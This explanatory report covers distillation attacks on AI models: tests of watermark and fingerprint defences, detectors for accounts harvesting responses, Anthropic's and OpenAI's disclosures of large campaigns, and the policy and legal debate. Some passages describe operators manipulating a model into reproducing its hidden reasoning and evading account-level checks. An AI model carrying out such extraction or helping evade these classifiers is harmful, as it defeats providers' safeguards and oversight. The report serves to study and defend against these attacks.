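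A third watermark, GINSEW, adds a wave with a secret frequency to the teacher's token probabilities and looks for the same frequency in the suspect model. Its signal-to-noise scores were all below $10^{-19}$, with or without the watermark. Liu and colleagues see the clearest separation between the two cases under QEDKS, but scores this small are probably rounding error.

A few dozen small training updates may be too few to pass a watermark on to a surrogate, although Diao and colleagues describe Sander's finding that a trace remained detectable even when only a small fraction of the training text was watermarked. All three watermarks changed the surrogates' accuracy by less than 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also tried processing the watermarked text before training, which partly weakened the radioactivity signal but cut the surrogate's fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173 or lower.

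A fourth method, DuFFin, asks the teacher and a suspect model the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they choose the same option. It doesn't change the teacher's responses.

| Model | Trained on the teacher's text? | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | No | 36.0% |
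| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 25.2% |

A real surrogate scored above a model that had not been trained on the teacher's output in only 2 of the 12 pairings, where 6 would be expected by chance. Two good models often agree because they are both right. Developers also tend to train the models in a family in similar ways, which may be why a smaller model from the teacher's family scored highest.

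### Finding the accounts that collect responses

Other defences look at the prompts before the teacher answers them. One, MMD (short for maximum mean discrepancy), turns each prompt into a vector and compares a new batch with a collection of ordinary prompts:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity of two prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are ordinary prompts, $y$ and $y'$ come from the new batch, and each bar is an average over pairs. If all three averages are 0.2, the result is 0. If the prompts in the new batch resemble one another much more (0.7) and resemble ordinary prompts slightly less (0.15), while the average among ordinary prompts stays at 0.2, the result is 0.6.

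Two older methods, PRADA and SEAT, also look for unusual patterns. PRADA examines the distribution of successive queries, and SEAT counts near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues gave each detector batches of 50 prompts.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

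QEDKS's prompts all grew out of three seed questions and look alike, while SeqKD's came mostly from real chat users, so there was little to detect. The false-alarm rates were measured on only four ordinary batches, so PRADA's 25% represents one wrongly flagged batch. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of ordinary batches would still have a 41% chance of flagging none of the four.

When few customers are imitators, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag many honest customers. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are collecting responses to train a rival, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 imitators and 999 honest customers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it still flags about 100 honest customers.

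Providers can combine the content of prompts with information about accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, advises American companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole enterprise. It also recommends subtly altering the responses to suspected imitators. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the options include reducing the reasoning, making the style inconsistent, and switching to a weaker model without notice. An honest business wrongly flagged this way would get worse answers for its money and have no way to find out why, whereas it could at least appeal against a refusal.

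### What the companies report

American providers began publishing accusations in early 2026. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a 12 February memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

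| Accused company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which supplies rewards for reinforcement learning rather than responses to imitate. Anthropic also thinks that some prompts were used to generate tasks for such training.

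Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" using network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific enough to check in principle, but the underlying records are private.

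Anthropic later made a larger accusation against Alibaba. CyberScoop reports 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it the "largest known distillation attack". That averages about 27 interactions per account per day, no more than a busy employee might send, so checking accounts one at a time would miss much of this activity.

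OpenAI's main disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, appeared on 30 September 2026. OpenAI says the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its stored conversations. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity started on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

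OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind everything. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models targeted, or say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot. The 16,000 requests are therefore only known to be attempts, and how much reasoning leaked is unknown. Independent researchers had reported related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

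OpenAI responded by banning or restricting accounts, tightening sign-up, and better protecting hidden reasoning across accounts and models. It also added checks that withhold output that might expose this reasoning.

On 12 October, Anthropic reported results for its new safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers, including usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic said the safeguards reduced harvested data by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's equivalent claim that distillers were getting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

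These numbers cover reasoning, not how much ordinary answer text rivals still collect. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the percentage excludes any operation it missed. It puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to requests, the classifier could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones.

Anthropic says its limits have also meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. In February it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often used those routes. Real students and researchers now face those checks too.

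### How much does distillation explain?

The US government has largely adopted the companies' view. In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and promised to share information and help companies coordinate. Lawfare found these measures underwhelming. In September, an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

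They justify "core" by the campaigns' size and sophistication, which show how much the companies wanted the responses but not how much of their models' ability came from those responses. The research described earlier suggests that traces can greatly improve reasoning, but a company that imitates Claude still needs a strong model to start from. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is also modest compared with the 1.2 million responses that OpenThoughts used to train one small surrogate. However, 1,000 well-chosen traces were enough for large gains in a 32B model, and Anthropic's count leaves out whatever DeepSeek collected from other providers.

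The agencies write that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two models on the list came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both well after R1's release in January. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, since DeepSeek kept updating its models.

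They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of only V3's final training run, excluding earlier research.

Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment about Anthropic's October accusation, according to The Straits Times.

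How much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation matters for policy on chip exports. Anthropic argues that this rapid progress does not show that export controls have failed, because much of it depends on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distillation on this scale also needs advanced chips, so restricting them would limit both distillation and direct training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each new generation of distilled American models locks in gains for Chinese developers just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggests in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that distilled abilities may not hold up as providers get better at detection.

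Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but others can't easily test it because the records behind it are private. An analyst quoted by ASIS International says such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

### Terms of service and the law

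The agencies and Anthropic accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* states that distillation in good faith is not illegal. The accusations concern how the companies obtained the responses and what they did with them.

The clearest claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access in China, and it accuses the three companies of breaking both its terms and its regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) questioned where "industry standard practice begins" and described the accusation as one of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's post cites no statute. The agencies also refer to violations of the providers' terms of use.

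A provider can enforce its terms by closing accounts, and the disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic have closed thousands. Suing a developer abroad would be harder, because the provider would have to show who was behind the fraudulent accounts and that the responses were used to train a particular model. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, neither the watermarks nor DuFFin could reliably establish that the responses had been used this way.
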